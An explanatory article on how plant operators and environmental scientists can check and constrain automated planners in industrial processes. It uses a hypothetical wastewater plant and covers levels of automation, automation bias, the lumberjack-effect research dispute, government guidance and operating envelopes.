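# Human oversight of industrial AI: how operators and environmental scientists can check automated decisions

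## What operators and environmental scientists have to check, and why automation makes it harder

Human oversight of industrial AI means checking, correcting and, where necessary, overruling software that decides how a physical process runs, such as distillation in chemical works, cooling in large buildings, or the treatment of drinking water and sewage. Engineers automated the lower layers of control in these plants decades ago. Planners are a newer kind of software that chooses target values or sequences of actions, using mathematical optimisation, machine learning or both. They have run the cooling of Google's data centres and a distillation column at the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials.

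Operators and environmental scientists are both supposed to notice when a planner gets something wrong. Operators run the process from the control room or on site, and environmental scientists judge how it affects water, air, soil and living things.

### The layers of an automated plant

A hypothetical wastewater plant treats 10,000 m³ of sewage a day and discharges the cleaned water into a small river, under a permit that limits ammonia and phosphorus. Bacteria in aeration tanks break down organic matter and convert the ammonia if blowers supply enough oxygen. An iron salt binds dissolved phosphorus into particles that settle out. In heavy rain, a storm tank holds water that the plant cannot treat at once.

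The lowest layer of the control system consists of sensors for dissolved oxygen, ammonia, phosphate, flow and tank level. The next layer consists of controllers. Each one compares a measurement with a target value, called the set point, and adjusts equipment to reduce the difference. If the set point for dissolved oxygen is 2 mg/L and the probe reads 1.6, the controller opens an air valve a little, takes another reading and adjusts again. The set point comes from outside the controller. In a conventional plant, a person chooses it and may leave it unchanged for months.

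In the hypothetical plant, an automated planner issues a new plan every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. Each time, it uses the latest measurements and a rain forecast to run a model of the plant several hours forward. The plan covers aeration, the dose of iron salt, and the filling or emptying of the storm tank.

Other devices limit what a bad plan can do. An interlock is a simple automatic device that forces a safe action when a limit is reached, whatever the planner's output. For example, if the flow past the dosing point stops, a switch cuts power to the chemical pump. The operating envelope is the wider set of limits on states and actions that the planner may not cross, and equipment or software outside the planner enforces it. When someone switches the planner off, fallback control takes over, which here means a fixed oxygen set point of 2 mg/L and a chemical dose proportional to flow.

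The same planner can run in two modes. In advisory mode, it proposes a change, such as an oxygen set point of 1.4 mg/L, and the operator decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop mode, it sends the new value straight to the controller without waiting for approval, though the operator can still intervene.

### How far water utilities have gone

The available figures on AI in water utilities measure different things and do not separate AI that advises operators from AI that controls the process directly. The firmest baseline, from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023), is a few years old. In a random sample of 49 large US utilities, 12 (24%) had used AI in some form. Those uses were experimental, manual or partial models, and none were continuous, integrated applications.

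Later figures come largely from vendors. According to Gadget's *Water management needs AI*, the equipment maker Xylem estimated in its 2025 trends report that around 15% of large utilities worldwide were using AI, and forecast 30% by 2026. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026), which Xylem published, cites 107 utility-led AI initiatives that the analysts Bluefield Research documented in 2025. That count doesn't show how many of the initiatives let software change a set point. Adoption is also uneven across the industry. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, found AI "almost nonexistent" in asset management, though maintaining ageing pipes and pumps is a different job from process control.

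A more useful guide to operations is *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026), a request for proposals from the Water Research Foundation, a US body that funds research for utilities. It describes utilities as "just beginning to pilot" specific uses of agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human input. It lists human-in-the-loop design, in which a person takes part in the system's decisions, among the things research has yet to establish. The foundation considered it infeasible for now to fully study whether such applications can be reproduced elsewhere.

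The foundation is also paying half the cost of a project at two working wastewater plants, Piscataway in Maryland and H.L. Mooney in Virginia. Stantec, the engineering firm leading the 31-month project, describes its "Intelligent Assets" product as embedded tools that turn engineering expertise into real-time guidance. WSSC Water (2026), the utility that runs Piscataway, announced the $150,000 grant in March 2026. It expects the tools to forecast treatment impacts and find savings in energy and chemicals. Both organisations describe software that informs operators, which amounts to advisory mode. If the project began when the grant was announced, it will finish in late 2028.

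Checking the software's decisions gets little attention as a problem in its own right. The Water Research Foundation's *Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Approaches to Utility Performance* lists the barriers to adoption as cost, data quality and integration, cybersecurity, and the need for new workforce skills. Of these, the need for new skills is the closest to the problem of checking decisions.

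### Two people, two views of the same plant

The operator works on a timescale of minutes to hours. At the invented plant, she has trend lines and alarms on a screen, a handheld meter, and whatever she can see, hear and smell on a walk round the tanks, but almost no information about the river. She can immediately change a set point, start a blower, refuse a plan or switch the planner off.

The environmental scientist works on a scale of days, months and seasons. He has the permit, laboratory results from samples of the discharge, and surveys of oxygen, ammonia, algae, and the insects and worms on the riverbed above and below the outfall. He can ask the plant manager to tighten the planner's limits, or report a breach to the regulator, but he cannot operate the valves himself. His data are also sparse. If he gets one sample a week, the planner makes 672 plans between samples, and a bad result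 does not show which plan was responsible. Similar delays already occur at small plants without a planner. Anuj Arora, who founded a treatment company, writes in Hindustan Times' *Automating wastewater treatment* that poor performance may be noticed only through odour, complaints, an inspection or a laboratory report, days after the process began to deteriorate.

The operator and the scientist can both miss some errors. Suppose the planner trims the iron dose every dry weekend, and phosphorus in the discharge rises by 0.5 mg/L, still below the alarm limit. At a flow of 10,000 m³ a day, an extra 5 kg of phosphorus enters the river on each of those days. The operator sees a slightly higher line on a chart and has no reason to think it matters. The scientist would recognize the problem, but his sample comes from Tuesday and doesn't capture the weekend rise.

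### Four questions a check can ask

At two in the morning, the planner lowers the oxygen set point from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L, and the operator wonders whether that is right. Her question could mean any of four things, each of which requires different evidence.

One check is whether the sensor readings match the actual conditions, because the planner relies on them. If the ammonia analyser has drifted and shows 1 mg/L when the tank holds 4 mg/L, the plan will be based on the wrong concentration. Testing a hand sample with a kit can reveal the error within the shift.

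She might instead check whether the plan follows from the planner's model, which means checking that 1.2 is the value that scores best given these measurements. A programming fault, a mix-up of units or an optimiser that ran out of time can produce a plan that scores badly under that same model. Nobody can redo the calculation by hand at two in the morning, but a second program might be able to.

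Operators and scientists also have to check whether the model still matches the plant. The model may assume clean diffusers, the perforated parts through which air enters the water. After two years of clogging, the same airflow delivers less oxygen, so ammonia rises even though the sensors are accurate and the arithmetic is correct. The evidence is a growing gap between the model's predictions and the plant's measured results, which may take days or weeks to stand out from ordinary variation.

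Finally, the objective may leave out something that matters. Suppose the planner minimises spending on electricity and chemicals while keeping within the permit. Low oxygen can cause the bacteria to give off more nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas that the permit may not cover. Or the river may be at its lowest in August, when a permitted load of ammonia does more harm to fish. Testing the sensors or the code will not reveal this error, because every part is working as specified.

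A check that settles one of these leaves the others open. Comparing a plan with the sensor readings, for example, won't reveal that a reading is wrong. The operator is best placed to test the measurements, and the scientist to question the objective. Judging the model takes both of them, since the operator knows that the blowers have been working harder and the scientist knows what has been leaving the outfall. There is an old argument that checking whether the plan follows from the model is not a job for a person.

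### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. Operators must still monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

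Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now control it like a beginner. When the process starts to swing, that operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged a correction.

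Operators' ability to diagnose faults also fades without practice. People recall knowledge well when they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

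An operator in active control has a mental picture of what the process is doing, made up of predictions and earlier decisions, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. But anyone who must take over quickly from an automatic system has to act on very little information. In the invented plant, the planner would have issued another plan or two before the operator had caught up. Manual control is usually needed when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

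Bainbridge thought monitoring was difficult too. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

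Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. As diffusers clog at the invented plant, for example, the controller pushes in more air to keep the oxygen reading at 2 mg/L, so the problem becomes visible only when the blowers reach full power.

Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster, weigh more variables and apply criteria more exactly than a person can. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make these decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply, and Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

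Bainbridge's paper is short and argues mostly from studies of manual control, vigilance and aircraft cockpits, with few measurements from automated plants. Its argument also applies more strongly to some processes than others. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and a sewage works gives them more time than an aircraft does because the tanks hold hours of flow and the bacteria can take days to respond to a change. However, the simplest remedy she offered was automatic shutdown, wherever that is easy and cheap. Sewage keeps arriving, so operators or control systems have to keep a treatment plant stable instead. Better computers did not remove the problem. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies in three fields to identify where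 the ironies persisted.

### Out of the loop, and too ready to agree

Later researchers named some of the problems this argument describes and began to measure them. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people take over more slowly and less well after automation has been doing the work. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences of taking people out of direct control: they miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the process, and lose manual skill. These effects appear in normal operation but are greater during failures. In the paper's example, a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not know of the trouble until the autopilot itself failed and the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

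The pilot lacked situation awareness, which means knowing the state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. Kaber and Endsley tested for these as perception, comprehension and projection. An operator at the invented plant has perception if she notices that ammonia is at 3 mg/L and rising. She needs comprehension to realise that the bacteria are short of oxygen, and projection to foresee that the discharge will exceed its limit before morning. A display can show her the ammonia level without helping her understand the cause or foresee the result.

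Advisory mode may not solve this, even though a person must carry out each action. Kaber and Endsley count a person who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop too, because accepting a plan does not exercise the skills of making one. An operator on a twelve-hour shift at the invented plant would face 48 plans, nearly all of them fine.

People who check a machine's decisions tend to agree with them. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what the machine failed to flag. *Automation* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both forms for NASA. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task with 100 events, and half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of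 those six on average, while participants without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. Participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, but they still followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one person never followed it.

Participants followed the aid, but when asked afterwards, they put its reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%. Blind faith therefore does not explain their behavior very well.

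The group with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. This makes it hard to judge an overseer by results, because a plant can improve on average after installing a planner while its staff become much worse at catching the few cases in which the planner is wrong. The participants were students at a simulator, not plant operators, so the exact rates should not be applied to plants. The tendency is harder to dismiss, because the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency, meaning reduced attention to an automated task when other work competes for it, in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

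### Oversight and control

In everyday use, "human oversight" can mean anything from an emergency stop button to an annual audit. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulation and standards for confusing these activities, and they propose separating control from oversight. Control is operational work done before or while the system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the event or is part of management and governance, and it involves detecting failures, correcting them, or giving people reasons to prevent future ones.

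In the invented plant, the interlocks, the operating envelope and the operator's power to refuse a plan before it takes effect are forms of control. The scientist's review of a season's river data is oversight. Some arrangements fit either description. Manheim and Homewood's example is a production line with a human quality inspector, which a company may describe as one system under human control or as an automated line with oversight. They leave the choice to management but want it written down, along with the risk each measure addresses and how it can fail.

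Two of their conclusions apply directly to how operators and scientists divide the work. First, any oversight requires at least the ability to detect failures, so a person who approves plans without understanding them well enough to recognise a bad one only appears to be a safeguard. Second, oversight meant to prevent harm requires control. If the scientist finds in June that low night-time oxygen is damaging the river, his finding protects nothing until someone with authority over the planner changes its limits or objective, or takes the decision away from it.

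## Deciding how much authority the planner gets

A plant that installs a planner has to settle which decisions the planner can make alone and which need a person. The terms "advisory mode" and "closed-loop mode" are only a rough guide, because each covers several arrangements in which the operator has different duties.

### From advice to autonomous action

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a decision on a ten-level scale. The table below groups the levels and applies each group to the same decision, whether to lower the oxygen set point at the invented wastewater plant from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L.

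| Level | How person and computer share the decision | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The operator chooses 1.2 mg/L and enters it |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options, narrows them to a few, or recommends one | The screen shows 1.2 mg/L, and she enters it or ignores it |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | She presses "accept" and the planner sends the value |
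| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The planner sends the value after ten minutes unless she presses "stop" |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it selects the event | The value is already in force when she reads about it |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | She has no part in the decision |

Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 4. At level 5, the operator still approves every action, but software carries it out. Closed-loop mode starts at level 6.

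Approval and veto both show the operator a plan and a button, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. If she is out at the tanks, approval keeps the old set point, while veto lets the new one take effect. Which is safer depends on the decision. Under approval, an unanswered request to lower the oxygen wastes a little electricity, but an unanswered request to fill the storm tank could send untreated sewage into the river.

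*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compared the two arrangements by having novice students work through an emergency procedure on a simulator, once with software that waited for their consent and once with software that mostly went ahead unless they intervened. With the second kind, they reacted about a fifth faster to a side task, which suggests they had some attention to spare. But they also felt more rushed, rating the time pressure at 28 out of 100 against 19, and their overall workload did not fall. These measures don't show which arrangement leads people to stop more bad actions.

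Even a planner that only gives advice can end up making more of the decision than its designers intended. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI tools often accidentally automate a person's decision process when they should support it, and that the person then gradually becomes a passive supervisor. At the invented plant, an operator who sees "1.2 mg/L" before looking at the trends may never form her own view.

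Sheridan and Verplank's scale mainly describes the choice of an action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea to four stages of work, each of which can have its own level:

- Information acquisition: software collects the ammonia readings and discards those from a fouled probe.
- Information analysis: it combines ammonia, flow and airflow, and estimates that the bacteria are short of oxygen.
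- Decision selection: it chooses a new oxygen set point.
- Action implementation: it sends that value to the controller.

The level of automation can differ between stages. A plant can fully automate the diagnosis and leave the operator to choose the remedy, or the operator can make the diagnosis and let it trigger an automatic response. Researchers call the combined amount the "degree of automation", which rises when software works at a higher level within a stage or reaches a later stage. Some systems can't be ranked against each other, such as a tool that diagnoses everything but recommends nothing and one that analyses little but suggests an action.

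### Sorting the decisions

The plant should choose a level of authority for each decision rather than one for the whole planner. It can begin by listing the decisions the planner would make and assessing the severity and reversibility of an error in each. Severity is how bad the result could be if a wrong value stayed in force until someone noticed. Reversibility is how long the plant and the river would take to return to normal after someone corrected the value. An aeration tank may recover within hours, but sewage that has reached the river cannot be retrieved.

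Time enters in two ways. Some actions can't wait for a person, whatever the consequences of getting them wrong. And once a wrong action has started, the harm may arrive before anyone can put it right. The staff of the invented plant might sort its decisions like this:

| Decision | Worst credible result | Reversibility | Time available | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen set point from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L | Wasted electricity or slightly more ammonia | Hours | Many hours | Closed loop |
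| Oxygen set point below 1.5 mg/L | Breach of the ammonia limit, harm to fish | Hours in the tanks, far longer in the river | Three hours before a breach | Approval |
| Iron dose | Weeks of extra phosphorus in the river | Slow | Weeks, but the evidence is also slow | Closed loop within a narrow range that the environmental scientist has agreed |
| Filling the storm tank | Untreated sewage in the river | None after discharge | Minutes | Closed loop, with a separate level switch |
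| Emptying the storm tank | Overloaded treatment | Hours | The action can wait | Approval |

When a decision is too fast for a person to check, the safeguard has to be something else. The lack of time is a poor reason to trust the planner. For the storm tank, the level switch and the operating envelope have to provide the protection. If a decision is too fast for a person, its consequences are severe and irreversible, and no outside device can contain a mistake, the planner should not make that decision at all.

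### A time budget for one bad set point

To find out whether a person can correct a mistake in time, the plant can add up the time each step of the correction takes and compare the total with the time before the mistake causes harm. Suppose the planner sets the oxygen too low at 02:00, and ammonia in the discharge would exceed the permit limit 180 minutes later. The operator takes 30 minutes to notice that ammonia is rising, 40 minutes to work out that the set point is responsible and not a faulty analyser or a failing blower, and 10 minutes to decide on a new value. Once she enters it, the process needs 60 minutes to recover.

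Spare time = 180 − (30 + 40 + 10 + 60) = 40 minutes

She notices at 02:30, finds the cause at 03:10 and corrects the set point at 03:20. The process recovers at 04:20, before the breach.

The forty-minute margin would disappear if every step took 30% longer, because the total would then be 182 minutes and the correction would come too late. Counting back from 05:00, she has to notice the problem by 03:10, so a 70-minute job at the far end of the site could use up the whole margin. The plant should therefore base the time budget on a bad night, when one operator is handling several alarms, instead of on averages from a quiet afternoon.

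People account for 80 of the 140 minutes in the budget, and training or a better display might shorten that time. The other 60 minutes depend on the blowers and the bacteria.

Now suppose the plant has no working ammonia analyser and relies on a laboratory result that arrives the next day. If detection takes 24 hours, the full response takes 1,440 + 40 + 10 + 60 = 1,550 minutes, which is 1,370 minutes (nearly 23 hours) more than the plant has. Faster diagnosis can't make up the difference, because the plant would exceed the limit long before the operator saw the result.

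A veto gives no protection in that case, and approval helps only if the operator can recognise the bad plan before it runs. The plant could install and maintain an analyser, which might bring detection time back to 30 minutes. Otherwise it has to either keep the set point within a range that is safe without correction or not let the planner make the decision.

### The cost of approving every plan

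If operators had to approve every plan, they would be interrupted every quarter of an hour, because the planner issues 96 plans a day. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 4.8 hours a day, or 2.4 hours of each twelve-hour shift.

Three minutes is also very little time to judge a plan. The same operator needed 40 minutes to trace a bad set point after its effects began to show. Under this routine she would probably read the summary and press "accept". As Kaber and Endsley pointed out, someone who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions is already out of the loop.

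The scientist can check plans more carefully if fewer of them need her approval. Suppose the planner may move the oxygen set point freely between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L, and only six plans a day contain anything that needs approval. She could spend 15 minutes on each, which would take an hour and a half a day. Nobody would check the other 90 plans beforehand, so the permitted range has to be one in which a wrong value does little damage, even when the planner repeats it. A small cut in the iron dose every dry weekend might stay within any limit on a single plan, so the scientist also needs a limit on the total over a month.

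### Does more automation slow people down?

The time budget allows a fixed 30 minutes for detection and 40 for diagnosis. Both may take longer if operators lose track of the process or get out of practice as the planner takes over more of the work.

In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Their hypothesis was the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that, under this hypothesis, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works as intended, but when it fails, people who had more of it do worse because they have lost awareness of the situation.

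The experiments used different tasks and rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, such as how quickly people found a fault. Two conditions tied on outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

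Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and around 0 if they have no consistent relation. The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no clear change, 1 worse |
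| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no clear change, 1 better |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |

The clearest result is that automation helps with routine work. The drawbacks were in the expected direction on average, but several experiments found none. The researchers also found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which counts against the common advice to settle for a medium level.

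The researchers did identify one step up in automation that seemed especially harmful, from analysing the situation to choosing or carrying out an action. In the six experiments where the more automated condition took this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over.

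The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of those researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. The recommendation may well be right, but the −0.90 doesn't show that the boundary always holds.

In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped completely and participants had to do its job by hand. The closest event at the invented plant would be the planner's server crashing, in which case fallback control takes over and the operator knows that something has happened. A planner that keeps running and issues a bad set point is a different problem. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of lost situation awareness, and results on situation awareness varied more between experiments. Its findings therefore apply more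 to coping without the planner than to catching its errors.

### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would carry over to professionals running complicated plants. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their experiment, in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

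Jamieson and Skraaning had already collected other results that didn't fit. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. A search of the data found 17 probable cases of crews being out of the loop, but after experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In a 2002 study at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. That study is a weak test because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

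The experiment with licensed crews, also from 2002 and another of the four, compared four degrees of procedure automation. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and that result supported the lumberjack effect, but their measured performance showed no matching decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning also criticised the meta-analysis itself. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they noted that only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect could guide design for simple work, but saw little support for it in complex settings.

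They questioned whether the ranking method could support any conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. One difficulty is that statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A small experiment can therefore produce a tie even when the effect is real, and a trivial difference in a large experiment gets the same rank as a dramatic one. The meta-analysis acknowledged that this coarse scoring could have made it underestimate trends.

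A further objection is that a system's level of automation can be hard to determine. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to score six realistic nuclear scenarios by how much the controllers, protections and automatic programs were doing, they could justify almost any ranking. According to a US aviation report they cite, several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a simple ranking. The invented plant could have the same trouble on an ordinary night, with a controller holding the oxygen, the planner choosing the set point and the operator running a dosing pump by hand. This is a good reason to assign authority separately for each decision, and to describe each arrangement in words instead of giving the plant a number.

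### What the dispute leaves standing

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most important point was that a valve in the simulator's pressure relief system failed to close, while the computerised procedures meant to help the crew kept working. A working aid could be expected to help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks or gives wrong advice.

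Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various readings were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real decline in performance. It also included no measure of routine work to compare with failures. Finally, they thought the operators' own reports of difficulty deserved more weight.

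Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain.

The objection about the valve seems right, but the nuclear results are still relevant to a treatment plant. If a blower trips while the planner is working normally, the operator is in much the same position as those crews, and more automation may help her. Her position is different if the planner chooses a harmful set point, and the experiment offers little reassurance about that case. Any plant that runs a planner for long enough will face both situations.

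Neither side has shown how large the effect is among professionals whose automation gives them wrong answers. Wickens and colleagues describe the application to complex workplaces as an open question. None of the experiments in the dispute tested wastewater operators, so the plant can't take its detection and diagnosis times from this literature. It would have to time its own staff with and without the planner running, and put the slower times in the budget. Letting operators keep choosing some set points is a sensible precaution where the process allows it, though the evidence doesn't establish how much skill or awareness this preserves.

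### Government guidance on active control

Official advice favours keeping people involved. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven other agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is mainly about machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but the agencies note that owners may also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation.

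The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the software's response. When a system only makes recommendations, operators and engineers can use the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution when AI acts directly on the process, since a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

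Where AI is changing the control logic, CISA and its partners recommend points at which a person has to intervene. Triggers can include a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. The planner at the invented plant might have to stop and prompt the operator when ammonia reaches 3 mg/L, when a second oxygen probe disagrees with the first, or when the plant switches from dry-weather to storm operation. Unlike a request every 15 minutes, these triggers alert the operator when the plan is more likely to be wrong.

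The agencies are firmer about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can produce plausible but false information. A planner that solves an optimisation problem is not a language model, but a plant might add one to summarise alarms or answer the operator's questions. If she relies on its answer that an alarm is false and bypasses an interlock, she has in practice used the model to make a safety decision.

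Unlike the EU's AI Act, the document imposes no requirements, and it doesn't change existing legal duties. It sets no minimum time for a person to respond and no maximum number of approvals in a shift, so a plant could claim to have a human in the loop even if its operator clicks through 96 plans a day. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, and they list keeping people in practice as one benefit of human involvement.

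## Setting limits outside the planner and putting it into service in stages

An operator doesn't have time to judge 96 plans a day properly, but she and her colleagues can set limits once, in advance, with time to debate them. The operating envelope then applies those limits to every plan. If the envelope at the invented wastewater plant keeps the oxygen set point between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L, nobody has to check tonight's plan for a set point of 0.3 mg/L. People still have to check that the limits are right, that the devices enforcing them work, and that the planner does no harm within them.

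This saves effort because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct. A short, proven program can confirm that the output is in order and stop the fast program from adding or losing items. If the output fails the check or arrives late, a slow and simple program sorts the list instead.

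A physical process rarely allows such a clean test, since nobody can say whether 1.6 mg/L is the "correct" oxygen set point. Sha instead uses a weaker test, which checks whether the plant would stay in a condition that a simple controller could keep stable. The system rejects any command that might take the plant out of that condition and allows the rest. These limits prevent certain types of damage, but a poor plan can still stay within them.

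### What the envelope contains

A hard limit sets the highest or lowest value an action or measurement may have. A rate limit restricts how quickly a value may change. If the oxygen set point can move by at most 0.2 mg/L per plan, a drop from 2.0 to 1.2 takes four plans, so the operator has most of an hour in which rising ammonia might reveal a problem.

Interlocks, such as the switch on the chemical pump, are cruder. They make no predictions and should keep working if the planner's computer fails.

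Some planners also reject actions whose effects they can't predict with confidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions work best from the results of earlier ones. The planner trains several neural networks on the same records, each from a different random start, and compares their predictions. It discards an action if the average prediction, plus a multiple of the spread of the predictions, would break a limit.

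Suppose the invented plant has an ammonia limit of 5 mg/L and adds twice the spread of the networks' predictions to their average. For plan A, the networks predict 4.2 mg/L on average with a spread of 0.2, which gives 4.6, so the plan passes. For plan B, they predict 3.9 with a spread of 0.7, which gives 5.3, so the planner rejects it even though its average prediction is lower.

This test takes place inside the planner, so it can't replace the envelope. Agreement between the networks is also weak evidence, because they all learned from the same records. Luo and colleagues found that their early models' predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so a model could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone. Several networks trained on such records might agree on an action's effect even though none of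 them had learned it.

### Switching to fallback control

When a plan breaks a limit, fallback control can take over, but a sudden switch can cause new problems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on systems that override unsafe commands, describes "chatter", in which control switches rapidly between two controllers and wears out equipment. At the invented plant, the fallback could take over when ammonia reaches 3.5 mg/L. If the planner regained control as soon as the reading fell to 3.4 mg/L, the blowers might speed up and slow down all night.

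One remedy is to set a lower threshold for switching back, such as 2.5 mg/L. Another is to keep the fallback running until a person has found the cause and switches control back. The plant can also make the change gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the outputs of the two controllers and shifting the weight from one to the other. A simple ramp does something similar. Moving the oxygen set point from 1.2 to 2.0 mg/L in steps of 0.1 every five minutes takes 40 minutes, which is gentle on the blowers but may be too slow if ammonia is about to exceed the permit limit. The time available must therefore cover both the transfer and the operator's response.

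Needless interventions can also lead people to disable a safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighter aircraft out of a dive. During its development, one pilot indicated that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false activation. The designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and that order proved critical to the system's acceptance. An envelope that overrides harmless plans every night similarly gives operators a reason to widen or bypass its limits.

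### The Simplex architecture

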